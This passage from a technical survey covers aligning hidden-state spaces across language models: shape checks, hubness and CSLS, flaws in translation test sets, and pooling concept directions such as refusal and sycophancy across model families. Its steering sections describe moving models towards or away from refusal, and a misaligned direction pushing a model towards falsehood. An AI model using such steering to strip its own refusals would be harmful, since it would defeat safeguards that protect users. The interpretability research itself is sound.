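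The evidence from Basque is weaker. The gap between Spanish and Basque shrank from 0.291 to 0.129, but 0.114 of that drop came from reducing every word to its dictionary form, which removes a real difference between the languages. Equalising the amount of text accounted for only 0.040, and matching the topics for another 0.008. Søgaard and colleagues had also tried to rule out undertraining by training Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words, and precision without a dictionary stayed at zero. But the new text came from the web, so if the English vectors still came from Wikipedia, the Finnish and English texts differed in domain. Such a difference was enough to bring even English–Spanish precision close to zero.

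Instead of measuring the mismatch afterwards, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, tried to prevent it during training. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{skip-gram}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}},$$

where the second term penalises differences in shape from a fixed set of English vectors, and $\beta$ sets its weight. With known translations, their best version raised precision from 15.2 to 16.9 per cent for Bengali, from 14.4 to 17.1 for Ukrainian and from 11.6 to 11.8 for Tamil. The gain was much larger when the English vectors came from a different algorithm and a different kind of text. Without a dictionary, ordinary training then gave 0.0 per cent for all three languages, while a shape penalty that needs no translations gave 13.5, 13.1 and 6.8.

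The same experiments cast doubt on the measures of shape. Over 25 training runs per language, Marchisio and colleagues found correlations between $\Delta$ and precision of 0.17, −0.05 and 0.05 within languages, and 0.57 when they combined the three. If $\Delta$ predicted translation quality, the correlation would be strongly negative, as it was for Søgaard and colleagues. For Ukrainian, every supervised version of the penalty improved precision but worsened $\Delta$. A measure that distinguishes Spanish from Finnish may therefore be useless for choosing between two layers or two sets of paired inputs, where the differences are smaller.

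### Rank order, neighbours and distances in language models

A shared space could in principle preserve a concept direction even if the models agree on which texts are close but not on how close they are. Several 2026 papers test how much of the shape models share, and their results differ partly because they measure different things.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected similarity scores for chance and found that vision and language models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on local distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to the whole space. It compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. To measure local agreement, it counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the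 two models shared. To measure global agreement, it compared the models' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using links with the shortest total length. Both kinds of agreement were above chance in all 204 pairs, and both generally increased with model size.

They then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models' distances for it diverge:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_A-\log \tilde d_B|}{\tau}\right).$$

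Here $\tilde d_A$ and $\tilde d_B$ are the rescaled distances, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the comparison stricter. The neighbour score fell to 85.6 per cent of its original value at $\tau = 1$, 39.2 per cent at 0.1 and 5.8 per cent at 0.01. The tree score fell in almost the same way.

Moderate mismatches in distance would produce falls this large. Suppose the difference between the log distances follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16, which corresponds to distances that differ by about 17 per cent. The average weight would then be $1/(1+0.16/\tau)$, or 86, 38 and 6 per cent for the three values of $\tau$. Whether 17 per cent is a small mismatch depends on how much the distances vary. If most texts are almost equally far apart, it could be as large as the differences between those distances. You et al. expected the scores to fall, and put more emphasis on their finding that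 larger models no longer agree much better than smaller ones when distances count.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical result that, under suitable conditions, the order of the distances among enough points determines their shape up to rotation and scale. Two models that agreed perfectly on this order for a very large set of texts would therefore also agree on relative distances. Models can share neighbours but differ in distances because they agree only partly on the order.

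Language models seem to resemble one another more than they resemble vision models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared ten language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, by ranking pairs of texts from near to far in each model. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. If the distances are about normally distributed, two models with that correlation would put two pairs of texts in the same order roughly 85 per cent of the time. But the distances are between next-token predictions, not hidden states. Models that predict text well will tend to make similar predictions, and they could do so even if their hidden states had different shapes.

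In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared hidden states from 23 base models using a chance-corrected version of CKA. They found that the models share relations between concepts, and that scrambling the context around the words makes this agreement collapse. CKA depends on the size of similarities as well as their order, so this is evidence that the models agree on more than which concepts are neighbours.

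They also studied how a word's hidden state moves when the prompt changes, for example from a neutral prompt to one about feelings. They predicted the movement $\phi_B(w)$ of a new word $w$ in model B from the movements of other words:

$$\hat\phi_B(w)=\frac{\sum_j s_A(w,j)\,\phi_B(j)}{\sum_j |s_A(w,j)|},$$

where $s_A(w,j)$ is the cosine between the movements of $w$ and $j$ in model A. The predictions were significantly better than chance. The method fits no rotation or other map between the models, and needs only that words which move alike in A also move alike in B. However, the main direction of movement explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance, so a single concept direction would miss most of what the models share here.

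Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also tended to be more similar to Qwen2.5-32B, which fits the undertraining explanation. Similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU score and only 0.31 with model size. But the comparison included smaller Qwen2.5 models, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate capability from the quality of the training data.

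You et al. did not test their distance measure between two language models, so it is still uncertain how closely distances agree in that case. Murphy and Brostow's steering results are indirect evidence that the distances agree fairly well, since a rotation worked almost as well as the best unrestricted linear map.

### Checks to run on paired inputs

The following checks use the known pairing of texts. Researchers should centre the hidden states, run the checks on texts they did not use to fit the map, and repeat them with the pairs shuffled.

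1. Compute the cosine between every two texts in each model and correlate the two lists, keeping the same order of pairs. Vulić and colleagues describe a version that sorts both lists first, which is unsuitable here. If three pairs have cosines of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in one model and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 in the other, the matched lists have a correlation of −0.5, but the sorted lists have a correlation of 1.
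2. Compute the triplet index of Soares and colleagues, the share of cases in which both models agree on whether text $i$ is closer to $j$ or to $k$. If ties are rare, unrelated models score 1/2 on average, whatever their widths and however many texts there are. Add the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours, which for 1,000 texts is about 1 per cent by chance.
3. Fit a rotation and a ridge map on one set of texts and compare their squared errors on another. If ridge does much better, fit the rotation again after equalising the variances in each model. An improvement would suggest that the models differ mainly by stretching.
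4. Repeat the first three checks on texts from the same domain as the concept. A good match on encyclopedia articles may not extend to conversations in which a model refuses a request.

Eigenvalue similarity and the usual approximation of the Gromov–Hausdorff distance add little to these checks because both ignore the pairing. Translation researchers use the approximation to estimate the largest gap between nearest neighbours after the best rotation, so it can also depend on a single outlier.

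### What a failed check means for one concept

Two models can fail every check of overall shape and still share a concept direction. Suppose model A places four texts at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), while model B places them at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first two texts are closer together than the last two in A, but further apart in B. The best rotation from A to B leaves A's coordinates unchanged. If the concept lies along the first coordinate in both models, the rotation maps it perfectly. If the concept is (1, 1) in A, the exact linear map sends it to (2, 0.5), but the rotation leaves it at (1, 1). The cosine between these two directions is 0.86, so the mismatch in shape causes a moderate error for this concept.

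If the check fails, the spaces' shape no longer gives a general reason to expect a rotation to map any concept correctly from one model to another. A low cosine after rotation is then hard to interpret, since the models may represent the concept differently or the rotation may have mapped it to the wrong place. A high cosine is more informative. If the rotation was fitted without the concept texts, and non-matching concepts score much lower, a poor overall fit is unlikely to have produced the agreement.

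Two models can also pass these checks and still represent the concept differently, because a concept that accounts for little of the variation hardly affects the results. Researchers can test the concept separately without fitting a map. In each model, they compute the cosine between the concept direction and the centred hidden state of each of a few hundred other texts, then correlate the two models' cosines. Kim and Han similarly describe directions by their cosines with fixed prompts. Unequal stretching can lower the correlation even when a linear map would match the concept exactly, so a low correlation is a reason to try a ridge map before concluding that the models disagree.

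## Scoring a map by retrieval

Researchers often score a map by retrieval. They map model A's hidden state for each new text into model B's space and check whether the nearest candidate is B's hidden state for the same text. The fraction of texts that pass is the precision at 1. This score is easier to interpret than a squared error, but it depends on the pool of candidates, the similarity measure and how closely the test texts resemble those used for fitting. A map can also retrieve almost every text correctly and still map a concept direction in A to the wrong direction in B.

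### Hubs in high dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, a few points tend to be the nearest neighbours of many others, while many points are not the nearest neighbour of any. This effect, called hubness, lowers retrieval scores because retrieval returns the same few hubs for many different queries.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted $N_k(y)$, the number of other points that have $y$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average count is always $k$, so hubness shows up only in how unequal the counts are. They measured this by the skewness,

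$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(N_k-\mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. For 10,000 normally distributed points and $k=5$, it rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 2.06 in 20 and 19.21 in 100.

The cause is visible in the squared distance from a query $x$ to a candidate $y$:

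$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot y.$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, and the second depends only on the candidate, so a candidate near the centre has an advantage with every query. In 3 dimensions this advantage rarely matters, because 10,000 points fill the space well enough that a query near the edge has neighbours near the edge. In 100 dimensions the points are too sparse for that. Almost every candidate is nearly perpendicular to the query, so distance from the centre often determines which candidate is nearest.

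Cosine similarity ignores vector length. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they used it on normally distributed points, but they did find hubs when each coordinate was drawn at random between 0 and 1, which puts the average point far from the origin. Uncentred hidden states resemble the second case, so centring them should help reduce hubs.

Hubness also rises with dimension in real data, but less steeply, because real data vary along fewer directions than they have coordinates. It also depends on how researchers turn a text into one vector. In *HypRAG* (2026), 6,980 queries each retrieved ten of 100,000 passages. Together they could retrieve at most 69,800 different passages, so at least 30 per cent had to go unretrieved. When the state of a single special token represented each passage, 97 per cent went unretrieved.

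### How least squares adds hubs

Least-squares maps make hubness worse. Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni (2015), in *Hubness and Pollution*, explain this with a basic property of regression. On the fitted texts, an unpenalised map splits each coordinate of B's states into a prediction and an error that is uncorrelated with it, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

The predictions therefore vary less than the real states and lie closer to the mean. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar limit for ridge regression, whose penalty shrinks the outputs further.

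If both sets of states are normally distributed and spread evenly over all dimensions, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of B's states in each dimension and $s_x$ that of the mapped queries. For a typical query, the candidate's own length then accounts for a share

$$\frac{1}{1+2\,s_x^2/s^2}$$

of the variance in squared distance. The share is one third when the spreads are equal and two thirds when the map halves the spread of the queries. The ranking of candidates then depends less on the query, and the same central candidates keep winning.

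Shrinking every direction equally would not change cosine similarity, but least squares shrinks the directions it predicts badly more than the others. Suppose model B places three texts on the same topic at (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), and a rotation sends model A's state for the first text correctly to (3, 1). A least-squares map that predicts the second coordinate badly might multiply it by 0.3, giving (3, 0.3). This has a cosine of 0.975 with the correct state but 0.995 with (3, 0). The third text also ends up nearest to (3, 0), which is now a hub, the nearest state for all three texts.

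Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect in translation from English to Italian. They called a word a hub if it was among the 20 nearest neighbours of more than five test words. With a ridge map, hubs made up 19.6 per cent of the top answers, compared with 0.6 per cent when they searched with the true Italian vectors. The largest hub, "blockmonthon", appeared in 50 nearest-neighbour lists. Training the map to rank the correct translation above wrong ones halved the share of hubs to 9.8 per cent and raised precision from 29.7 to 38.4 per cent.

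Shigeto and colleagues instead reversed the regression, mapping the candidates into the space of the queries so that the candidates shrank rather than the queries. On synthetic data, precision rose from 13.8 to 87.6 per cent and the skewness of $N_1$ fell from 24.19 to 0.46. They used Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to any shrinkage, so the gain would probably be smaller with cosine. The reversed regression also produces a different map, so a good score for it is not evidence that the forward map, which carries steering vectors, works well.

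A rotation does not shrink anything, so it avoids this source of hubs, but it leaves existing hubs in place. Ormazabal and colleagues measured hubness as the smallest percentage of target words that are the nearest neighbours of a given share of the source words. They avoided skewness because it divides by the standard deviation, and it came out unusually high for two nearly identical spaces. In their mapped Finnish and English vectors, with 200,000 words in each language, 0.12 per cent of the English words (about 240) were the nearest neighbours of 10 per cent of the Finnish words (20,000). For Spanish, the figure was 0.58 per cent.

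### Correcting for hubs with CSLS

Conneau and colleagues proposed a correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. For a mapped state $x$ from model A and a state $y$ from model B, it is

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-r_B(x)-r_A(y).$$

Here $r_B(x)$ is the mean cosine between $x$ and its $K$ nearest neighbours among B's states, and $r_A(y)$ is the mean cosine between $y$ and its $K$ nearest neighbours among A's mapped states. A hub is close to many queries, so its $r_A(y)$ is high, which lowers its score. Conneau and colleagues used $K=10$ and found that 5 and 50 gave essentially the same results.

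Suppose three texts have the following cosines, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ belong to the same text.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| $x_2$ | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| $x_3$ | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

By plain cosine, $y_1$ is the nearest neighbour of all three queries, and precision is 33 per cent. With $K=2$, the penalty $r_A$ is the average of the two highest values in each column, which gives 0.775 for $y_1$, 0.60 for $y_2$ and 0.525 for $y_3$. For the second query, $r_B(x_2)$ is (0.75 + 0.70)/2, or 0.725. Then

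$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x_2,y_1)=1.50-0.725-0.775=0,$$
$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x_2,y_2)=1.40-0.725-0.60=0.075.$$

The correct answer, $y_2$, now ranks first. The third query's top candidate changes from $y_1$ to $y_3$ in the same way, the first query's remains $y_1$, and precision rises to 100 per cent. As *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out, $r_B(x)$ is the same for every candidate, so only $r_A(y)$ can change which one ranks first.

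CSLS can raise scores a lot without any change to the map. With the same rotation, it raised Conneau and colleagues' precision from 77.4 to 81.4 per cent for English-to-Spanish word translation, and from 53.5 to 69.5 per cent for Italian-to-English sentence retrieval. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also reports that CSLS improved precision on embeddings from multilingual language models. Two retrieval scores are comparable only if both use CSLS or neither does.

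If precision jumps when researchers switch to CSLS, the mapped states have a hub problem. The switch does not change the mapped honesty direction or its cosine with model B's own honesty direction, so it does not repair the pooled axis.

### Flaws in the test items

Many translation papers report precision on MUSE, a set of dictionaries for 110 language pairs that Conneau and colleagues compiled automatically. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) had speakers of German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi label the test words for those languages. About a quarter of the words were proper nouns.

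Names are a poor test of whether a map preserves meaning, because their vectors depend heavily on the training text. The German and Danish test sets shared 279 names, yet one mapping method translated 89 per cent of them correctly from English into German and only 51 per cent into Danish. When Kementchedjhieva and colleagues switched to German and English vectors from less similar sources, precision on names fell from 83.0 to 37.6 per cent, while precision on common nouns fell only from 69.0 to 64.0. They then removed the names and compared five mapping systems again. For Arabic, the RCSLS system had ranked below a supervised version of the VecMap system, but now came first. For Danish, RCSLS had seemed far worse than both versions of VecMap, but now beat one and equalled the other.

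For language models, the counterpart of a name is a prompt whose topic is easy to identify. If the test pool contains one prompt about volcanoes and one about tax law, a map can match them by topic alone. A high score on such a pool doesn't show that the map preserves the difference between an honest and a deceptive answer. A harder test uses many prompts on the same topic.

Paired inputs also make surface matches easy because both models usually read the same words. The problem is milder in MUSE, where Church (2025), in *Comparable Corpora*, counted 113,286 English–French pairs, 73,471 of them spelled the same in both languages. Researchers can make retrieval depend more on meaning by giving one model the original prompt and the other a paraphrase.

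Missing translations cause the opposite error, making correct answers count as wrong. Church notes that MUSE gives *banque* for "bank" but omits *banc*, the translation for a river bank. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues checked the two best systems, RCSLS and VecMap, by hand on 1,125 words from English to Bulgarian. According to the dictionary, RCSLS alone was right on 125 words and VecMap alone on 50, which gave RCSLS a lead of 6.7 percentage points. But VecMap had also given a valid translation that the dictionary lacked for 73 per cent of the 125, and RCSLS had done so for half of the 50. They report that counting these translations as correct reduces the lead to 0.1 points, though their counts give about 0.8.

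Near-duplicate prompts have the same effect. If the pool contains "How do I pick a lock?" and "How can I pick a lock?", a map that returns the second for the first scores zero on that prompt, even though it has preserved nearly everything that matters. Researchers should remove near-duplicates from the pool or accept any of them as correct.

The third flaw is leakage between training and test items. Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, examined twelve MUSE dictionaries for Romance languages. On average, 299 of the 1,500 test words, or 20 per cent, shared a dictionary form with a word in the training list. The French test set, for example, contains *perdent* ("they lose"), while the training list contains *perdre* ("to lose"). If a map has already been fitted to the verb, this item tests only whether it finds the right ending. To prevent this, Czarnowska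 and colleagues built dictionaries that keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

A random split of prompts causes leakage when both sides contain paraphrases of the same text or texts from the same template, such as the claims that Ahmad and colleagues used. Researchers should instead split by template, scenario or source document. For a concept axis, they should also keep every text about the concept out of the fitting set.

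MUSE is also weighted towards common words, and precision can fall sharply on rare ones. Czarnowska and colleagues found that precision from Catalan to Portuguese was 83 per cent for the 10,000 most frequent words but 40 per cent for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000. A map fitted and tested on ordinary web text may similarly do much worse on the unusual prompts that safety researchers care about, such as those where a model hides its reasoning.

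### A case where the score decides the winner

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* shows how much the choice of score can matter. The study fitted three kinds of map between small single-language models in nine languages: a rotation, an affine map (a ridge map with a constant term) and a small neural network. It used about 5,000 translated sentences per language pair, 80 per cent for fitting and 20 per cent for testing. The averages below are for the final layer. The larger pool adds the fitting sentences to the candidates.

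| Map | Precision at 1, test pool (%) | Precision at 1, larger pool (%) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7 | 77.5 | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4 | 66.3 | 0.439 |
| Neural network | 80.9 | 64.3 | 0.456 |

In all 36 language pairs, the affine map had a lower squared error than the rotation but worse retrieval from the larger pool. A researcher who reported only squared error would have recommended the affine map.

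The study's explanation is that all three methods minimise squared error, while retrieval by cosine depends on angles, which only the rotation is guaranteed to preserve. Hubness is probably part of the cause. The affine map can reduce its squared error by shrinking the components it predicts badly, which pushes different sentences towards the same central neighbours. Rescoring the maps with CSLS, which penalises hubs, would test this. If hubs are responsible, the affine map's score should improve more than the rotation's.

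The larger pool also hurt the flexible maps more, lowering precision by 15 points for the affine map and 17 for the neural network, compared with 11 for the rotation. Lazaridou and colleagues had found that items used for fitting can crowd the neighbour lists of new items, a problem they call pollution, and the larger drops fit that pattern. The random split may have put related sentences on both sides, but that would probably help the flexible maps most, so it is unlikely to explain the rotation's lead.

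### Why good retrieval does not vouch for one direction

A map can retrieve well with most directions right and a few badly wrong, because each text only has to land closer to its partner than to the other candidates. Suppose hidden states vary equally along 100 directions, and a map carries 99 of them perfectly but reverses the last. A mapped state then has an average cosine of about 0.98 with its partner and typically between −0.1 and 0.1 with any other state, so retrieval is almost perfect. If the reversed direction is truthfulness, the mapped direction has a cosine of −1 with model B's truthfulness direction, and steering with it would push model B towards falsehood.

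The errors in the monolingual study are large enough to make this a practical concern. At layer 8 of 12, the rotation retrieved 98.1 per cent of sentences from English to French and 92.2 per cent from English to Arabic, even from the larger pool. But across four language pairs, the difference between the mapped and true states was 0.79 to 0.93 times as large as the true states. If the two sets of states have the same overall size, the fit is only 0.57 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

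Between 88 and 93 per cent of the squared error lay outside the ten directions in which the target model's states were largest. The study concludes that the error does little harm because the model barely uses the remaining directions. This conclusion is reasonable for whole sentences but less certain for a single concept. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, concept vectors were concentrated in a few dominant directions, so a map like this would probably preserve their main component well. But the differences between a concept and its close neighbours may lie in the remaining directions, where the map does badly.

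The study also tested whether the German model could use the English model's rotated states. It replaced the German model's hidden state for one country with the rotated state for another. This made the second country's capital more likely in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for the German model's own states and about 50 per cent for random ones. Any rise in the capital's probability counted as a success, although the study describes this as flipping the prediction. The study then applied the same rotations to other kinds of fact. In the four largest sets, the rotated states improved on random states by 58 to 64 per cent as much as the German model's own states did. This is stronger evidence than retrieval that a rotation carries usable content, but replacing a whole hidden state does not test any single direction within it.

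To test a concept direction, researchers can retrieve concepts instead of texts. They map A's directions for many concepts into B's space and check whether each lands nearest to B's direction for the same concept. The candidates should include close neighbours, such as empathy when the concept is warmth, because a pool of ten unrelated concepts makes the task too easy. High precision over all concepts can hide a failure on the concept being studied, so researchers should also report the rank of its correct match and the gap in cosine between that match and the best wrong one.

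## Putting more than two models into one space

To average concept directions from ten models, researchers need one shared space and a map into it from each model. They could fit a rotation between every pair of models, but ten models make 45 pairs, and the maps need not be consistent. Mapping a direction from Llama directly to Qwen can give a different result from mapping it through Mistral. Researchers have four main ways to build a shared space.

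| Shared space | How a concept direction gets there | Main source of false agreement or error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | A map from each other model into the reference model's space | Peculiarities of the reference model |
| Anchor coordinates | Its cosines with the hidden states of fixed prompts | Extra weight on the prompts' main directions |
| Generalized Procrustes analysis | A rotation of each model onto the models' common average | Rotations that fit noise |
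| Multi-set CCA | A linear map for each model, chosen to maximise agreement | High correlations between unrelated data |

### Reference models and hub languages

A reference model is the simplest choice, because it requires only $M-1$ maps and the pooled axis is immediately usable in one real model. But the choice of reference can change how similar two other models look. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rotations of models A and B into the reference model's space, the cosine between their mapped unit directions is

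$$v_A^{\top}R_A^{\top}R_B\,v_B.$$

The matrix $R_A^{\top}R_B$ maps B's direction into A's space through the reference model's space. If all three spaces have exactly the same shape, every reference gives the same result. Otherwise, a reference that matches A or B poorly can hide agreement between them.

Translation researchers call the reference language a hub, and they usually choose English. *Should All Cross-Lingual Embeddings Speak English?* (Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2019) mapped ten languages into one space, using each in turn as the hub. English was the best hub for only 17 of the 90 translation directions. In a second set of seven languages, which were more distant, it was best for 7 of 42. Using English instead of the best hub lowered precision by an average of 1.3 points in the first set and 1 point in the second.

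These averages overstate the gain from choosing a better hub, because Anastasopoulos and Neubig picked the best hub for each direction after seeing the test results. English was also better than a randomly chosen hub in both sets, so it is a reasonable default, although Russian's average advantage over a random hub was about four times as large as English's among the distant languages.

Individual results varied more. When the method aligned only Azerbaijani and English, precision from Azerbaijani to English was 20.7 per cent with English as the hub and 13.2 per cent with Azerbaijani. For Galician to Portuguese, the two choices of hub gave 53.5 and 53.6 per cent. The method trains its maps by gradient descent, whereas an exact Procrustes rotation between two languages gives the same result whichever one stays fixed. With rotations, the choice of hub therefore matters only when there are three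 or more languages.

A hub that suits one task may not suit another. Anastasopoulos and Neubig trained a part-of-speech tagger on Portuguese and applied it to Galician. Its accuracy was 36.5 per cent with Portuguese as the hub and 25.5 per cent with Spanish, even though Spanish was the best hub for translating between Portuguese and Galician. Researchers who pool concept directions should therefore repeat the analysis with each model as the reference and report the range, rather than choose the reference by its retrieval score.

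### Anchor coordinates and the ten behavioural axes

With anchor coordinates, researchers don't have to choose a reference or fit maps. They run the same $N$ prompts, called anchors, through every model. For each model, they subtract the anchors' average hidden state from each anchor's hidden state and scale the results to length one. These vectors are the rows of a matrix $\hat A$. They represent a unit concept direction $v$ as $\hat A v$, the list of its cosines with the $N$ rows. The list has $N$ entries whatever the model's width, and rotating the model's hidden states does not change it.

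Kim and Han used 300 anchors, 20 from each of 15 tests in HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks. They compared five instruction-tuned models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. For each of ten behavioural axes, they took the difference between the mean last-token states on 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. They then converted these directions to anchor coordinates and computed the cosine for every pair of models. Averaging their pairwise cosines gives the following.

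| Axis | Mean cosine among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Mean cosine of Gemma with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Emotion (anger or joy) | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Factual questions | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Racial bias | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Gender bias | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.57 | −0.08 |
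| All ten | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The 0.79 figure excludes Gemma. With Gemma included, the mean over all pairs is 0.55. Kim and Han describe Gemma as a systematic exception but do not explain it. Gemma may represent these behaviours differently, or the difference of means may estimate its directions poorly. Sadeghi and Becker found that a direction estimated this way barely separated true from false texts in the Gemma model they studied.

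Differences between benchmarks could account for some of the agreement, but not most of it. For four axes, the positive and negative prompts came from different benchmarks. The toxicity axis, for example, contrasts toxic online comments with news articles, so it also reflects the difference between comments and news. These four axes had a mean cosine of 0.81 among the four families, but the mean was still 0.78 for the six axes whose positive and negative prompts came from the same benchmark.

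The choice of layers also favoured agreement. Kim and Han considered seven depths in each model and chose the layer that maximised the cosine between families. Five models allow 16,807 combinations of depths, so a fair estimate of chance agreement would require running the same search on shuffled data. Kim and Han report that the cosines were stable across a broad range of middle layers, which suggests that the search did not create the agreement, though it could have raised the average.

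### Why anchor coordinates favour the main directions

Kim and Han give no chance level for their cosines, and $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.058, would be too low. The dot product of two models' directions in anchor coordinates is

$$(\hat A_A v_A)^{\top}(\hat A_B v_B)=v_A^{\top}\big(\hat A_A^{\top}\hat A_B\big)v_B.$$

The matrix in brackets is the cross-covariance of the normalised anchors, up to a constant factor. A ridge map with a very heavy penalty is also approximately this matrix, so anchor coordinates, like that map, tend to move unrelated directions closer together.

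To see how, write $\hat A=PSQ^{\top}$, where the columns of $Q$ are the main directions of the anchors and $S$ holds their singular values $s_j$. Converting $v$ to anchor coordinates multiplies its component along the $j$-th main direction by $s_j$. If two models arrange the anchors in the same shape, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the components of their concept directions, the cosine becomes

$$\frac{\sum_j s_j^2\,a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2 a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2 b_j^2}}.$$

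Suppose the two main directions have singular values 5 and 1, and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8) in one model and (0.6, −0.8) in the other. The cosine between these concept directions is −0.28. In anchor coordinates they become (3, 0.8) and (3, −0.8), and their cosine rises to 0.87.

Unequal variances across the anchors' directions can raise the chance level considerably. If the variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on over 300 directions, two random vectors have a typical cosine of about 0.2 in anchor coordinates. If the concept directions are also concentrated in this way, the typical cosine between unrelated concepts is about 0.5. The observed 0.79 would still be above chance, but by much less than a comparison with 0.058 suggests. Three of the benchmarks that supplied anchors also supplied prompts for the axes, although no prompt appears in both sets. The anchors' main directions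 may therefore separate the same benchmarks that the axes do.

The obvious remedy is to compute cosines between *different* axes in different models, such as refusal in Llama and sentiment in Qwen. Kim and Han show a two-dimensional plot in which the axes form separate clusters, but they do not report these cosines.

### What carried over to an unseen model

Kim and Han also left out each model in turn and trained detectors on the other four. The mean AUROC was 0.95 for the four similar families and 0.74 for Gemma. The 0.95 came from logistic regression on the source models' anchor coordinates, not from the averaged direction, so it does not show how well the pooled axis detects a behaviour. Pooling also added little. With Mistral left out, training on Qwen alone gave an AUROC of 0.951, and training on all four other models gave 0.956.

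A separate test used a classifier to predict which of the ten axes a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 0.83 for the four families and 0.16 for Gemma, compared with 0.10 for guessing. It often confused the two bias axes, and on Mistral it labelled nearly all the racial-bias prompts as gender bias. Kim and Han conclude that the two biases share a region of the space. But these are the only two axes whose positive prompts come from the same benchmark, so the classifier may have learned to recognise benchmarks.

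For steering, they averaged the directions into a vector $c$ in anchor coordinates and mapped it into the unseen model as $\hat A^{\top}c$. This step multiplies each component by $s_j$ again. In the two-dimensional example, even a model's own direction would come back as (15, 0.8), whose cosine with the original (0.6, 0.8) is 0.64.

The pooled vector still had effects in Mistral, although the model's own directions usually had larger ones. Going from the strongest push away from refusal to the strongest push towards it raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points with the pooled vector and by 31 with Mistral's own direction. For sentiment and emotion, the pooled vector had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own directions.

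The largest gain in the share of outputs that a safety classifier judged safe was 46 points, the difference between 54 and 100 per cent on the XSTest benchmark. Without steering, the share was already 86 per cent, so pushing towards refusal added only 14 points, while a random direction added 2. On JailbreakBench, the pooled vector raised the share from 33 to 65 per cent, while a random direction raised it to 47. The outputs judged safe could include harmless nonsense as well as refusals.

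### Generalized Procrustes analysis

Generalized Procrustes analysis needs neither anchors nor a reference model, because it rotates all the models onto their common average. With $X_m$ as the hidden states of model $m$ on the paired inputs, it minimises

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert X_mR_m^{\top}-G\rVert_F^2,\qquad G=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}X_mR_m^{\top}.$$

No formula gives all the rotations at once, because each depends on the average and the average depends on them. *Generalized Procrustes Analysis* (Gower, 1975) proposed an iterative method. Apart from an optional step that rescales each dataset, the method works as follows.

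1. Subtract the average row from each $X_m$ and adjust the overall sizes if they differ greatly. If the widths differ, add columns of zeros to the narrower matrices.
2. Start with $G=X_1$. Rotate $X_2$ onto $G$ and replace $G$ with the average of the two. Add the remaining models in the same way.
3. Hold $G$ fixed and rotate every model onto it with the Procrustes map.
4. Recompute $G$ as the new average. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sum of squares stops falling appreciably.

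Neither step 3 nor step 4 can increase the sum of squares. Rotating all the models together doesn't change that sum, so the result has no natural orientation. Gower therefore finishes by using the principal axes of the average as coordinates.

Gower tried the method on three judges who had scored nine beef carcasses for seven characteristics. Without rescaling, the average configuration accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the judges' scores, which corresponds to a mean fit of 0.67 between pairs of judges. But rotating one set of random scores onto another of the same size would give a fit of about 0.7, so the 78 per cent is not good evidence that the judges agreed. Gower had no sampling theory for the method and warned that "spurious similarities might be introduced".

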